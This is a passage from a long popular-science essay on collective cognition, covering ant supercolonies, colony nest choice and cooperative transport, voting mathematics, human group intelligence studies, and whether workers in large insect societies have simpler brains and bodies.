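The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is hard to explain with any theory based on family ties. Ships and cargo have carried it around the world, and outside its native range it forms supercolonies, in which ants from separate nests mix freely, share food and raise each other's young. One supercolony stretches about 6,000 kilometres along the coasts of southern Europe. Each nest has many queens, and workers move between nests, so relatedness between nestmates is close to zero. Workers therefore raise young that are no more closely related to them than any other ant nearby.

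Hamilton's rule predicts that selection should not maintain such behaviour, yet these ants are among the most successful invaders on Earth. One explanation is that relatedness depends on the population used for comparison. Two ants from the same supercolony are unrelated by the standards of their own population, but close kin compared with the ants of a rival supercolony, which they fight to the death. Competition between supercolonies might then favour helpful workers. But supercolonies are few and enormous. By Nowak's rule for competition between groups, with ten supercolonies of a million ants each, selection would favour helping only if recipients gained more than 100,000 times what helpers lost.

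The ants' history is a better explanation. Supercolonies occur in fewer than 1 percent of ant species, and Strassmann and Queller point out that insects that live this way descended recently from ancestors with closer family ties. The workers evolved to help in family colonies and have already lost the ability to mate, so they cannot easily go back to breeding alone. If selection no longer maintains their helpfulness, harmful mutations should slowly build up in the genes that only workers use. Researchers could look for this buildup, as others have looked for extra variation in the cooperative genes of bacteria. So far, the Argentine ant shows that a society can outlast the family ties that produced it, at least for a while, but not that near-strangers could have built one from the start.

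### Norms without mind-reading

Insects do not have to understand one another's intentions at any stage in this history. Family structure first made helping worthwhile, fixed castes then took away the alternatives, and policing reduced what was left to gain by cheating. Humphrey's clever apes and Tomasello's foragers had to predict their partners, but a honeybee worker can keep her sisters from breeding by eating eggs that smell wrong.

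Powell (2023) argues in *Social norms and superorganisms* that this policing is a system of social norms. In Powell's account, a norm exists where a community enforces a rule collectively against individual offenders, whatever their rank or kinship to the enforcers. Lions are intelligent and hunt together, but they don't retaliate against pride members who hang back, so they have no norm against it. Ant, bee and wasp workers enforce a rule against workers laying eggs, sometimes with 99 percent success. They also control the diet of larvae and kill surplus queens. In some queenless ants, an individual who tries to claim a higher rank is sprayed with a secretion, and low-ranking workers then attack her.

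Powell accepts that insects probably have no idea of the rules they enforce, and is willing to call these rules "functional" social norms to avoid confusion with the human kind. Powell defends calling them norms by analogy with eyes, which evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates but have the same name because they do the same job. But human norms and insect policing don't do entirely the same job, because people can make a rule about almost anything, argue over it and repeal it within a generation, while insects police little except who gets to breed.

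Powell also plays down kinship as a cause of policing, because many colonies have several queens or a queen with several mates. But the comparison by Hughes et al. suggests that such colonies evolved after workers had lost their independence. Policing is also consistent with kin selection even though a bee ignores how closely she is related to a particular egg-layer, because the theory depends on average relatedness across the colony. A worker can do as well as the theory requires by eating every egg that seems worker-laid, without recognising who laid it. In a few ant species, the workers have lost their ovaries and need no policing.

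## When does a group think better than its members, and when worse?

A honeybee that eats another worker's egg helps enforce a rule she presumably doesn't understand. Insect colonies make decisions in much the same way. A colony of house-hunting ants can move into the better of two nests even if no ant has compared them.

A group may think better than its average member but not better than its best one. It may also succeed only because it has more members who might find the answer. If one in ten animals can solve a puzzle alone, a group of seven has a 52 percent chance of including at least one that can, even if the seven ignore each other. To account for this, Sehner and colleagues combined the scores of marmosets tested alone into imaginary groups. Real groups solved more of the puzzles than the imaginary ones, and solved them faster.

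### How ants choose a home

Ants of the genus *Temnothorax* live in rock crevices and hollow acorns, which break easily, so their colonies often have to move. A colony usually has a few hundred workers at most, and according to Inside Science none of them is in charge. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a move unfolds.

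Scouts leave the damaged nest to search for a new one. When a scout finds a cavity, she assesses its darkness, ceiling height and entrance width. If she accepts it, she goes home and leads a nestmate back to it, which is called a tandem run. The follower inspects the cavity too, and may then fetch others. Each recruit can bring more recruits, so recruitment speeds up through positive feedback. Once the number of ants in the new nest passes a threshold, called the quorum, the recruiters generally switch from leading nestmates to carrying the rest of the colony there, including the young and the queen.

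The colony will choose well only if better nests gain recruits faster. An ant might visit both nests and recruit only to the better one, hesitate longer before recruiting to a poor one, or accept any nest that meets her own fixed standard and otherwise keep searching. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) models the last rule, which is the simplest for the ant. The simulated ants don't remember earlier nests. Their standards vary around an average of 5, a poor nest has a quality of 4 and a good one 6, and each ant makes some error in judging. With these arbitrary numbers, an ant accepts the good nest on 76 percent of visits and the poor one on 24 percent.

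A quorum can turn this difference into a reliable choice. Suppose ten scouts inspect each nest independently, and the colony starts moving to a nest once five of them accept it. The good nest reaches five acceptances 98 percent of the time, and the poor nest 7 percent.

The threshold rule also explains behaviour that looks like comparison. Robinson and some of the same colleagues had earlier offered nine colonies a poor nest 30 centimetres away and a good one 120 centimetres away. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, while those that found the poor one first often moved on. The simulated ants did the same without comparing nests. The researchers then put a radio tag on every worker in six colonies and offered each colony one dark nest and two bright ones. The results strongly suggest that individual ants weren't choosing the best nest they had seen, though seeing one nest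 might still have changed how an ant judged the next.

The rule depends on the ants having different standards. A better nest satisfies more ants, so the number of acceptances measures its quality. If every ant had the same standard, the colony couldn't tell apart two nests that both met it. Hasegawa, Mizumoto and colleagues (2017), in *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units*, compare the colony's choice to vision, in which cells that each either respond or stay silent can together register how strong a light is.

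Counting acceptances can favour the wrong option when one option gets more visitors. If all ten scouts at the best nest accept it, but 20 out of 100 accept a worse one, the worse one wins the count. In Hasegawa and colleagues' simulations, counting was always better when every option had the same number of visitors, but choosing the first option to reach a quorum was sometimes better when the number varied.

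A colony's size can also change its decisions. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, warmed the ground under ants of the species *Ooceraea biroi* until the colony left its nest. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures. They explain this with a model that balances excitation between neighbouring ants against inhibition across the whole colony. The temperature at which the ants leave is therefore a property of the colony, not of any single ant.

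### When one ant chooses better

Having many scouts helps a group choose among many options. *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012) reports that lone *Temnothorax rugatulus* ants chose worse among eight nests than between two, but colonies did about as well with either number, because each scout needs to visit only a few sites. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) concludes that colonies evaluate options in parallel, whereas a lone ant compares them with each other. Comparison also makes a lone ant easier to mislead. Hasegawa and colleagues cite experiments in which an inferior third nest changed which of two others a lone ant preferred, but did not change the preferences of colonies.

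In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013), colonies and lone ants chose between two nests that differed in brightness. Colonies chose the better nest more often than lone ants when the difference was small, but less often when it was large.

Recruitment can explain both results. Suppose each round of recruitment increases the better nest's supporters by 20 percent and the worse nest's by 10 percent. If each nest starts with one supporter, after ten rounds the better nest has 6.2 and the worse has 2.6, so a difference that one ant could barely detect has become a clear lead. Feedback also amplifies accidents. If the worse nest happens to start with three supporters and the better one with one, the worse nest still leads after ten rounds, by 7.8 to 6.2, and may reach the quorum first.

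A bigger difference in quality usually overcomes such a head start, but not always. A lone ant has nobody to follow, so she visits both nests and easily notices a big difference. Most ants in a colony judge only one site, and National Geographic reports that colonies put less effort into comparing the options than lone ants do. Sasaki compared this to buying the best-known electric fan online without looking at the others.

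### Votes and shared mistakes

Voting shows the same effects in a simpler form. Suppose three people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, a little more often than any one voter. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, less often than any one voter. Both effects grow with the number of voters. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result in 1785.

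It also depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. In the last column of the table, each person is again right 60 percent of the time on average, but everyone finds the same questions misleading. Each person has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30 percent chance on the other half.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | Majority right if each averages 60% but all share the same weak spots |
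|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 59.4% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 53.9% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 2.1% | 50.0% |

When the voters share weak spots, a larger group does worse. It gets nearly all the easy questions right but nearly all the misleading ones wrong, and in this example it loses more on the misleading questions than it gains on the easy ones. Copying does less harm, but the copied votes add no information. If two of the three voters repeat what the third says, the group is right 60 percent of the time, the same as one person voting alone.

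### Trails that trap a colony

Many ants recruit by laying a chemical trail from food to the nest, and each ant that follows the trail and finds food adds to it. In 1990 the Belgian biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues let Argentine ants cross a bridge with two equal branches, and fitted a formula to their choices. If $A$ ants have already used one branch and $B$ the other, the next ant takes the first branch with a probability of about

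$$\frac{(20 + A)^2}{(20 + A)^2 + (20 + B)^2}.$$

Suppose that 100 ants have used a trail to weak sugar water when a richer source appears. The next ant has a 97 percent chance of taking the old trail. Even if ten ants find the richer source and each lays a double dose of scent on the way home, the next ant has only a 10 percent chance of following them. This example ignores evaporation, which slowly weakens an unused trail, but ants are still using the old one.

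Real colonies get stuck in this way. Deneubourg and colleagues offered colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, a weak sugar solution and later added a richer one. The ants mostly kept going to the weak one, although they chose the richer one when both appeared together. Such a colony would do better if a few foragers ignored the trail.

Larger colonies may be more prone to crowding. In the model in *The Trail Less Traveled*, ants cannot tell two trails apart if the amounts of scent on them are similar. Colonies concentrate on one trail only above a threshold number of foragers, and smaller colonies spread out as if they weren't recruiting. Scent evaporation also helps, because it removes outdated information. According to Nautilus, a pharaoh ant trail grows stronger each time it leads to food and fades when it hasn't for a while.

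Army ants can become trapped by following one another, even without food to attract them. They are nearly blind and follow the scent and touch of the ants ahead. If a group loses the main column, its leading ants may run into the trail of those at the back, and the group then marches in a circle, strengthening the trail with every lap. The American naturalist William Beebe described such a circle in British Guiana, about 370 metres around, which took each ant two and a half hours per lap. It lasted two days, and many ants died before a few strayed and led the rest away.

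A house-hunting ant colony can also commit to a site too early, but its quorum makes this less likely. The ants lead one another to a site slowly until enough of them have accepted it, and only then begin the rapid carrying that makes the choice hard to reverse.

### Ants and people with the same puzzle

It is hard to compare how well a group and its members think, because they seldom face the same problem. A single ant, for example, doesn't choose a home for a colony unless an experimenter makes her do so. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) used a problem that works at any size and for both people and ants. People and some ants can carry a large load together, so the researchers gave both the task of moving a T-shaped object through two narrow doorways, a kind of task mathematicians call the piano movers' problem.

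The T fits through only if the carriers turn it in a particular order, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end into the first doorway, fails. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions. The ants were longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*), about 3 millimetres long. Their T smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second doorway. The people moved a wheeled T by its handles. According to IFLScience, both species worked alone and in groups, with about 7 or about 80 ants and 6 to 9 or 26 people in a group.

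Some human groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and could not speak or gesture, so they could tell what their companions wanted only from how the load moved. This put them in much the same position as the ants, which also use scent, though it hardly helps in this puzzle.

Ants did better in larger groups. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* estimates that very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, small groups eventually solved it about half the time, and large groups always did. Pooling separate attempts can't explain the improvement, because each group had one load and could make only one attempt at a time.

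People did worse in groups than alone when they couldn't talk. A person working alone solved the puzzle within about a dozen attempts roughly 60 percent of the time, but silent groups solved it only about 17 percent of the time. Groups that talked succeeded about 75 percent of the time, though they were slow because they often discussed a move for tens of seconds before making it. The laboratory's own account, the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, concludes that talking groups performed about as well as their average member but not as well as their best.

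On average, people did better than ants. Headlines about ants outsmarting people are based on a small overlap, in which the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

### A memory that no ant has

Ant groups improve because they have a memory that their members lack. In Dreyer and colleagues' simulation, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds. She then tends to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving at her point of contact, and more strongly in a larger group. When one ant changes direction, a seventh of the pull changes in a group of seven, but only about 1 percent in a group of 80.

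A large group therefore keeps moving in the same direction. When its load hits a wall, the group slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Small groups move erratically and return to the same dead ends. A large group's memory of its direction lies in how all the ants are pulling, and it lasts even though individual ants constantly let go and others replace them. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) describes the whole team's movement with the equations for a single moving particle.

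This memory is short and contains no map of the puzzle or record of what the group has tried. Carrying teams depend on new information from outside. CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, reports that they get stuck in dead ends until single ants that know the way free them. Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues (2020), in *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments*, scattered small cubes between a load and a nest. Single ants could pass between the cubes, but the load could not. When it got stuck, ants that weren't carrying it explored up to about 10 centimetres around it, and some came back, took hold and pulled towards a way out.

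These teams could still get through when cubes blocked about 55 percent of the arena to the load, and beyond about 60 percent few mazes had any solution. They did much better than a simulated ring that rolled towards the nest with some random shaking. When the simulated ring could sense its surroundings up to 10 centimetres away, it nearly matched the ants, and a longer range made no further difference.

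*Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes how a team of ants carrying a load stops pushing towards the nest when it is blocked and swings from side to side, which helps it get round the obstacle. No ant plans the swinging, which comes from the conflict between the forces on the load.

Adding ants to a group carrying a load helps only up to a point. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, a small robot pulled on the load in place of an informed ant, and groups of a particular size responded most. Ants in a group that is too small don't pull together, and a group that is too large has so much momentum that an informed leader can hardly turn it.

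Size also doesn't help ants that don't work on a shared load. In *The interplay between maze complexity, colony size, learning and memory in ants* (Saar, Gilad and colleagues, 2017), colonies of the desert ant *Cataglyphis niger*, whose workers forage alone, searched mazes for food. Larger colonies sent out more workers but took longer to find the food in the more complex mazes.

### Harder mazes

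In 2026 the same laboratory published a follow-up in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The researchers gave groups of longhorn crazy ants mazes of varying difficulty. According to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, they kept the weight of the load per ant constant, so larger groups had no advantage in strength. Small and large groups did about equally well in simple mazes, but the larger groups did better than the small ones as the mazes became more difficult.

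The researchers also simulated tilting and shaking the maze. The simulation did about as well as the ants in easy mazes, where "the load would eventually fall out", according to a statement by Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, quoted by Popular Science. It did worse in hard mazes. It improved when they made the forces more like those of ants, for instance by applying them to the load's edges and letting individual pullers briefly change the load's direction. Even then, they had to adjust the model for each maze, whereas the ants apparently followed the same rules in all of them.

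Shaking the tilted maze was enough to solve the easy versions, so solving those shows little about how well a group thinks. The harder mazes need something from the ants. Feinerman says it is still unclear whether this comes from the brains of individual ants or from properties of large groups that nobody has yet studied. In Dreyer and colleagues' puzzle, 80 ants did better than 7, which points to the group as the source, since the ants were the same in both.

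### Why silent people did worse

Silent human groups decided much as a majority vote does. Force meters on the handles showed that a few people started pulling and the sum of their pulls set the direction. Everybody else quickly joined in. The obvious move in the puzzle is wrong, so most people's first guess was probably wrong, as in the right-hand column of the table, and a vote could only make the group more likely to make that mistake.

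People in the silent groups also seem to have suppressed better ideas. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people who cannot discuss a move try to guess which one the others will choose and choose it too, even if they think another is better. Everyone may then support a move that nobody would have picked alone. Each person saw only part of the puzzle from one side of a large T, which may have made this worse.

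So the ability to predict others, which is part of social intelligence, could help silent groups agree on a wrong move. Ants don't need to guess what their nestmates think, because they all follow the same rule. A person can choose between several approaches, which helps when working alone but makes it harder for a group to coordinate unless its members can talk.

The experiment tested one puzzle, which Dreyer and colleagues chose partly because it is deceptive. Giancotti adds that the groups had no pens, computers or training, and little time to think, so they couldn't use much of what makes human teams effective. *Better together?*, published in 2026, tested people on a different task, assigning rooms. Groups beat individuals on the easy versions, although several earlier studies had found that groups help most with hard tasks. The difficulty of a problem doesn't by itself predict whether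 a human group will do better than its members.

### Does social sensitivity make a group smarter?

If talking helps people combine what they know, groups whose members understand each other well should solve problems better. Anita Woolley, an American organisational psychologist, and four colleagues tested this with 699 people in groups of two to five, in a study published in *Science* in 2010. The groups worked on varied tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In a first study of 40 groups, a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 percent of the differences in performance. It also predicted how well the groups later did at a harder task, playing draughts against a computer.

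This factor was only weakly related to the members' average intelligence or to that of the cleverest member. It was higher in groups whose members did well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people look at photographs of eyes and pick the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. It was lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

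The correlation with the eyes test was modest, at about 0.26, so differences in social sensitivity accounted for about 7 percent of the differences between groups.

In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and three colleagues combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor and that groups with more women did better because their members were more socially perceptive. How a group worked together, such as how well it divided up the work, mattered more than how skilled its members were. The combined sample is much larger than the original, but it comes from researchers who had proposed the idea.

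Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson, however, reanalysed data from several of these studies in 2017 and concluded that a single general ability explained little of how groups performed on particular tasks. Part of the disagreement is about whether 43 percent is strong evidence. With five tasks, the leading factor must explain at least 20 percent of the variation even if the tasks have nothing in common, and 43 percent corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.29 between tasks. Woolley and her colleagues can fairly reply that the leading factor in tests of individual intelligence also tends to explain between 30 and 50 percent.

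Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta raised a more serious objection the same year. In three studies with 312 people, they found that the intelligence of the members accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, and that neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a group more intelligent. People who did well on the eyes test also tended to score higher on intelligence tests. Once the researchers accounted for members' intelligence, social sensitivity had no effect on general group performance, though it helped a little on one task.

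The two sets of results conflict, and the larger sample favours Woolley's. But in all these studies social sensitivity was a trait people already had, along with their intelligence, schooling and verbal skill, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. A stronger test would sort people into groups by their score on the eyes test while keeping intelligence scores equal across groups, much as Proto and colleagues sorted students by Raven scores before having them play the prisoner's dilemma.

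## Do the members of a superorganism lose abilities of their own?

Most ant workers have lost the ability to mate. In *Individual versus social complexity, with particular reference to ant colonies*, Anderson and McShea (2001) reviewed the evidence for an earlier suggestion that workers in highly social ant species are simpler than those in species with simple societies, and concluded that it was right. In large, complex colonies, workers tend to specialise, come in several physical forms and have little competence of their own, while the colony as a whole can do more.

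Workers in such colonies do give up breeding, and *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* supports the idea that colony growth leads to specialisation. But specialists aren't necessarily less intelligent. A surgeon does a narrower range of work than a village doctor, and we don't usually consider surgeons less intelligent for it. Biologists have therefore looked for simplification in workers' brains, especially in the mushroom bodies, which handle learning and memory in insects.

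### Why a worker might need less brain

A worker can use her nestmates' knowledge instead of her own. Argentine ants connect their nests with scent trails, and the shortest trails last because scent on long routes evaporates faster than ants can renew it. Lihoreau, Latty and Chittka (2012), in *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects*, call these trails an "externalized memory", since an ant can follow one without remembering where anything is. Ants recognise nestmates by a shared colony smell, so a worker has only one smell to learn, however large the colony grows.

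One worker's failure also matters less when others try the same job. If a job needs only one success, such as finding a new source of food, a better brain that raises each worker's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent improves the group's chance by less as more workers try.

| Workers who try | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 50% each | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 60% each | Gain from better brains |
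|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 9 points |
| 5 | 96.9% | 99.0% | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 99.90% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |

With ten workers, the better brains hardly help. But in many other jobs, individual ability still matters. If house-hunting scouts became too simple to tell a good nest from a poor one, the quorum would have no preference for good nests to amplify.

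Brains also use a lot of energy. Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, found that the brain accounted for 38 percent of a resting worker's energy use in one small species and 6 percent in the species with the largest workers. If the brain used half as much energy, the same food could support about 23 percent more resting workers in the small species, but only about 3 percent more in the large one.

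Sterility then changes which brains natural selection favours. Dunbar's social brain hypothesis assumes that an animal that keeps track of its allies and rivals leaves more offspring. A sterile worker can't gain offspring by outwitting her nestmates or forming a coalition against them. Perl and colleagues point out that natural selection usually acts on her mental abilities only through the number of new queens and males her colony produces. Humphrey's ratchet, in which competition between rivals favours ever cleverer animals, therefore has little effect among workers who don't compete to breed.

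Some insects in which females do compete to breed fit this explanation. Females of the bee *Megalopta genalis* may nest alone or share a nest, and those that share fight over who breeds. Lihoreau and colleagues report that the dominant females have much larger mushroom bodies than their subordinates, and larger ones than females who nest alone, although a lone female does all the work herself. Breeding females in several social wasps show a similar enlargement. Winning might cause the enlargement, though, or females with larger mushroom bodies might be more likely to win.

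### Smaller learning centres in wasps and farming ants

The idea that social life enlarges the brain was proposed for insects before it was proposed for primates. In the nineteenth century the French biologist Félix Dujardin noticed that mushroom bodies take up far more of the brain in social bees than in beetles such as cockchafers, and he linked them to intelligence. But in a later comparison of 22 species of bees, wasps and their relatives, large mushroom bodies were just as common in solitary species as in social ones. According to Lihoreau and colleagues, they appeared in this group when some wasps stopped eating plants and began to rear their young on other insects, about 90 million years before social life did. Finding that prey and remembering the way back to a nest probably took more learning than eating leaves.

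Social life therefore did not create the large mushroom bodies of bees and wasps, and in one family it may have reduced them. *Distributed cognition and social brains* (O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues, 2015) compared 29 species of wasps, some solitary and some living in colonies of various sizes. The calyces, the cup-shaped parts of the mushroom bodies that receive signals from the senses, were relatively smaller in social species than in solitary ones. In WHYY's *How social societies may play a role in insect brain size*, O'Donnell explains that a solitary wasp has to solve every problem herself, while the members of a colony share the work, like parts of an extended nervous system.

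This is good evidence that members of a society can get by with smaller learning centres, but it does not show that workers become simpler as colonies grow. Among the social wasps, O'Donnell and colleagues found no link between calyx size and either colony size or how different queens were from workers. The reduction apparently came when wasps first began living in colonies. If becoming a superorganism simplified workers' brains, the species with distinct castes should have had smaller calyces than the paper wasps, whose helpers may still become queens.

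Fungus-growing ants fit Anderson and McShea's account better. Some species have fewer than 100 workers, all alike, and others have several million workers of many sizes. Riveros Rivera, Seid and Wcislo (2012), in *Evolution of brain size in class-based societies of fungus-growing ants (Attini)*, used published measurements from 18 species. Among species with only one form of worker, those with larger colonies had smaller brains for their body size. Their olfactory lobes, which process smells, seemed to be larger, as one might expect in a colony that relies on scent, but this result changed when the researchers left out unusual species or allowed for shared ancestry.

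Within a single colony, workers with narrow jobs can also have smaller brains than expected for their size. Soldiers of the army ant genus *Eciton* mostly bite whatever threatens the column. They are larger than the other workers but have brains of about the same size, according to BioMed Central's *Brains versus brawn* (2018). The regions for learning and smell are small even for a brain of that size. *Brains versus brawn* suggests that selection for an efficient colony can favour less brain tissue in workers with limited behaviour.

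### What harvester ants' brains cost to run

Brain size is an indirect measure, so Perl and colleagues measured the energy brains use. They chose 11 species of *Pogonomyrmex*, the harvester ants of American grasslands, which all live mainly on seeds, so differences in diet were unlikely to explain differences in brains. They removed workers' brains intact and recorded how fast each used oxygen over about an hour.

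After accounting for body size, the researchers found that the colony size of an ant species made no difference to how much energy its workers' brains used per gram, or to their brain size relative to body size. Brains of workers from species with larger colonies did use less energy per gram, but those workers were also larger, and larger ants' brains used less energy per gram. The results therefore don't support the idea that larger societies demand more thought, or the idea that workers in large colonies need to think less.

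Perl and colleagues still write in their discussion that energy use per gram falls as societies become more complex. This is true of the raw figures, but in their own analysis body size explains the fall. The result counts against the social brain hypothesis in these ants, and it gives little support to the opposite idea, that larger colonies make workers' brains weaker. With only eleven species, the study could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

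The study shows that brain size can be a misleading guide to energy use. Workers of *Pogonomyrmex rugosus* have brains weighing 0.229 milligrams, twice as much as those of *P. occidentalis*, but their brains use slightly less energy, 1.64 microwatts compared with 1.76.

### Larger colonies with larger brains

Some ants show the opposite pattern. Coto and Traniello (2021), in *Brain Size, Metabolism, and Social Evolution*, cite a comparison of *Cataglyphis* desert ants in which workers of species with large colonies had significantly larger brains than workers of species with small ones. *Cataglyphis* workers forage alone, so they have to find their own way however large the colony is.

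Coto and Traniello also describe a comparison between the weaver ant *Oecophylla smaragdina* and the garden ant *Formica subsericea*. Workers of the two species have similar-sized bodies, but weaver ants live in much larger colonies, with specialised workers and elaborate teamwork. The weaver ants had larger mushroom bodies, the brain's learning centres, with lower activity of an enzyme that indicates how much energy nerve cells use. Their larger learning centres apparently used less energy, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of either growth or decline.

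A worker's job can affect its brain more than its society does. *Social Brain Energetics* (Coto and Traniello, 2022) cites a study of *Pseudomyrmex spinicola*, an ant that lives in partnership with a plant. In larger colonies, the foragers had larger mushroom bodies, which are learning centres in the brain, but the workers that specialised in defence had smaller ones. In several ant species whose workers come in distinct sizes, the small workers, which do many jobs, have proportionally larger mushroom bodies than the large ones, which mostly guard the nest or process food. In the leaf-cutter *Atta cephalotes*, the mid-sized workers, which cut leaves, have relatively large mushroom bodies and smell-processing lobes. The smallest workers, which tend fungus gardens in the dark, have a relatively large central complex, a region that helps coordinate movement.

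The evidence from bees is also mixed. Perl and colleagues report that social life is associated with larger brains in some bees, but that across bees as a whole, diet and the number of generations a year matter a great deal. Even two related species of small carpenter bee differ. In *Ceratina australensis*, where sisters may share a nest, the dominant sister has enlarged mushroom bodies. In *C. calcarata*, mothers living with their grown daughters have smaller mushroom bodies than females just founding a nest, according to *Reduced neural investment in post-reproductive females of the bee Ceratina calcarata*.

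The biologists Wulfila Gronenberg and Andre Riveros suggested that brains should grow as small societies of individuals become more complex, and shrink in large societies organised by class, where each member does a narrow job. This would reconcile many of these results. *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain* applies the same idea to the orchid bee *Euglossa dilemma*, whose females have relatively large mushroom bodies. A female may found a nest alone, guard it and later dominate her daughters, so she needs a wide range of behaviour. The proposal is plausible, but it can fit almost any result unless researchers decide in advance the point at which brains should start to shrink. The wasps don't fit it well, because social species without distinct castes already had smaller mushroom bodies.

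New abilities may also need too little extra wiring to show up in such measurements. A honeybee worker tells nestmates where food is by dancing, and decoding the dance involves at least five senses. But when researchers compared these workers with queens, males and species that don't dance, they found no special nerve connections for it. Some paper wasps recognise one another's faces, but their visual brain regions are no larger than those of close relatives that can't. Lihoreau and colleagues note that a few hundred artificial neurons are enough for basic face recognition. If gaining an ability can leave brain volume unchanged, so can losing one, and these studies could fail to detect either.

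### What a single ant can still do

Testing what workers can do is more direct than weighing their brains. House-hunting ants suit this kind of test because some biologists have argued that workers lost the ability to compare nests once their colonies could choose without it. Sasaki and colleagues measured how long single ants and whole colonies of *Temnothorax rugatulus* took to move when they had one or two nests to choose from.

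An ant with no memory of earlier nests should decide faster, on average, when she has two nests to choose from than when she has one. In the simple threshold model, she accepts a good nest on 76 percent of visits and a poor one on 24 percent. She therefore needs an average of 1.3 visits when only the good nest is available and 4.2 when only the poor one is, which averages 2.7 across the two cases. When both are available and she visits them at random, she accepts on half her visits and needs two on average.

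The real ants were slower with two nests, which suggests that they remembered the first nest and spent time comparing it with the second. Colonies, whose scouts inspect different nests at the same time, decided faster with two than with one.

So the workers of this species can still compare nests, even if they rarely have to. The tagged ants in Robinson and colleagues' experiment apparently were not picking the best nest they had seen, but that does not show that they had lost the ability to compare. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that workers might need this ability when a colony has split between two sites and has to reunite. *Temnothorax* colonies are small, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a leaf-cutter worker from a nest of millions could do.

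Workers in large colonies can still learn. A honeybee's mushroom bodies, brain regions involved in learning and memory, grow before she begins to forage and grow further as she gains experience outside. Solitary bees show similar growth with experience, so honeybees have not lost this kind of flexibility by living in colonies of tens of thousands.

### Cheaper armour

The clearest evidence that workers become simpler comes from their bodies. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, analysed X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species, nearly all of them ants. A computer program measured how much of each insect's volume was cuticle, the hard outer skeleton. Cuticle protects an ant from predators, infection and drying out, but building it takes a lot of nitrogen. Cuticle made up 6.6 to 35 percent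 of workers' body volume.

In the 325 ant species with complete data, workers from larger colonies had less cuticle for their size. Colony size explained more of the variation than diet or climate did. Predators and fungus-growers had thicker cuticle than ants with a mixed diet, perhaps because their food contains more nitrogen. Workers in larger colonies were also larger, although some biologists had expected them to be smaller.

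Matte and colleagues think thin armour and large colonies each made the other more likely to evolve. A colony that uses fewer resources to raise each worker can raise more of them, and a large colony can protect its members in other ways. The researchers compare this to armoured knights giving way to archers, who fought at a distance and so needed less protection. Many thinly armoured ants likewise fight at a distance, spraying poison instead of stinging. When they tested which change drove the other, models in which thin armour led to large colonies did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

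The study measured armour, not cognition. A worker with a thinner cuticle has probably lost some of her ability to survive alone, but she could be as good at learning as any other. Matte and colleagues suggest that the nitrogen saved on cuticle could go into muscles and brains as well as into more workers, and they list brain size among the things to study next. In University of Maryland's *Ant Societies Rose by Trading Individual Protection for Collective Power*, Matte compares the ants to the cells of a body, which can be simpler than free-living cells because they cooperate. The comparison is well supported for armour, but there isn't yet enough evidence to extend it to minds.

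### Have human brains shrunk?

Mammals might follow the same pattern as wasps. O'Donnell told National Geographic that the naked mole-rat would be a good test, and it does have the smallest brain for its body size among mole-rats. But this is only one species, and it also lives underground in the dark, so we can't conclude that colony life was the cause.

Humans share knowledge on a far larger scale, and some researchers think this has made their brains smaller. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, used measurements of 985 skulls of modern humans and their fossil relatives to estimate when the trend in brain size changed. They found that the increase in brain size sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago.

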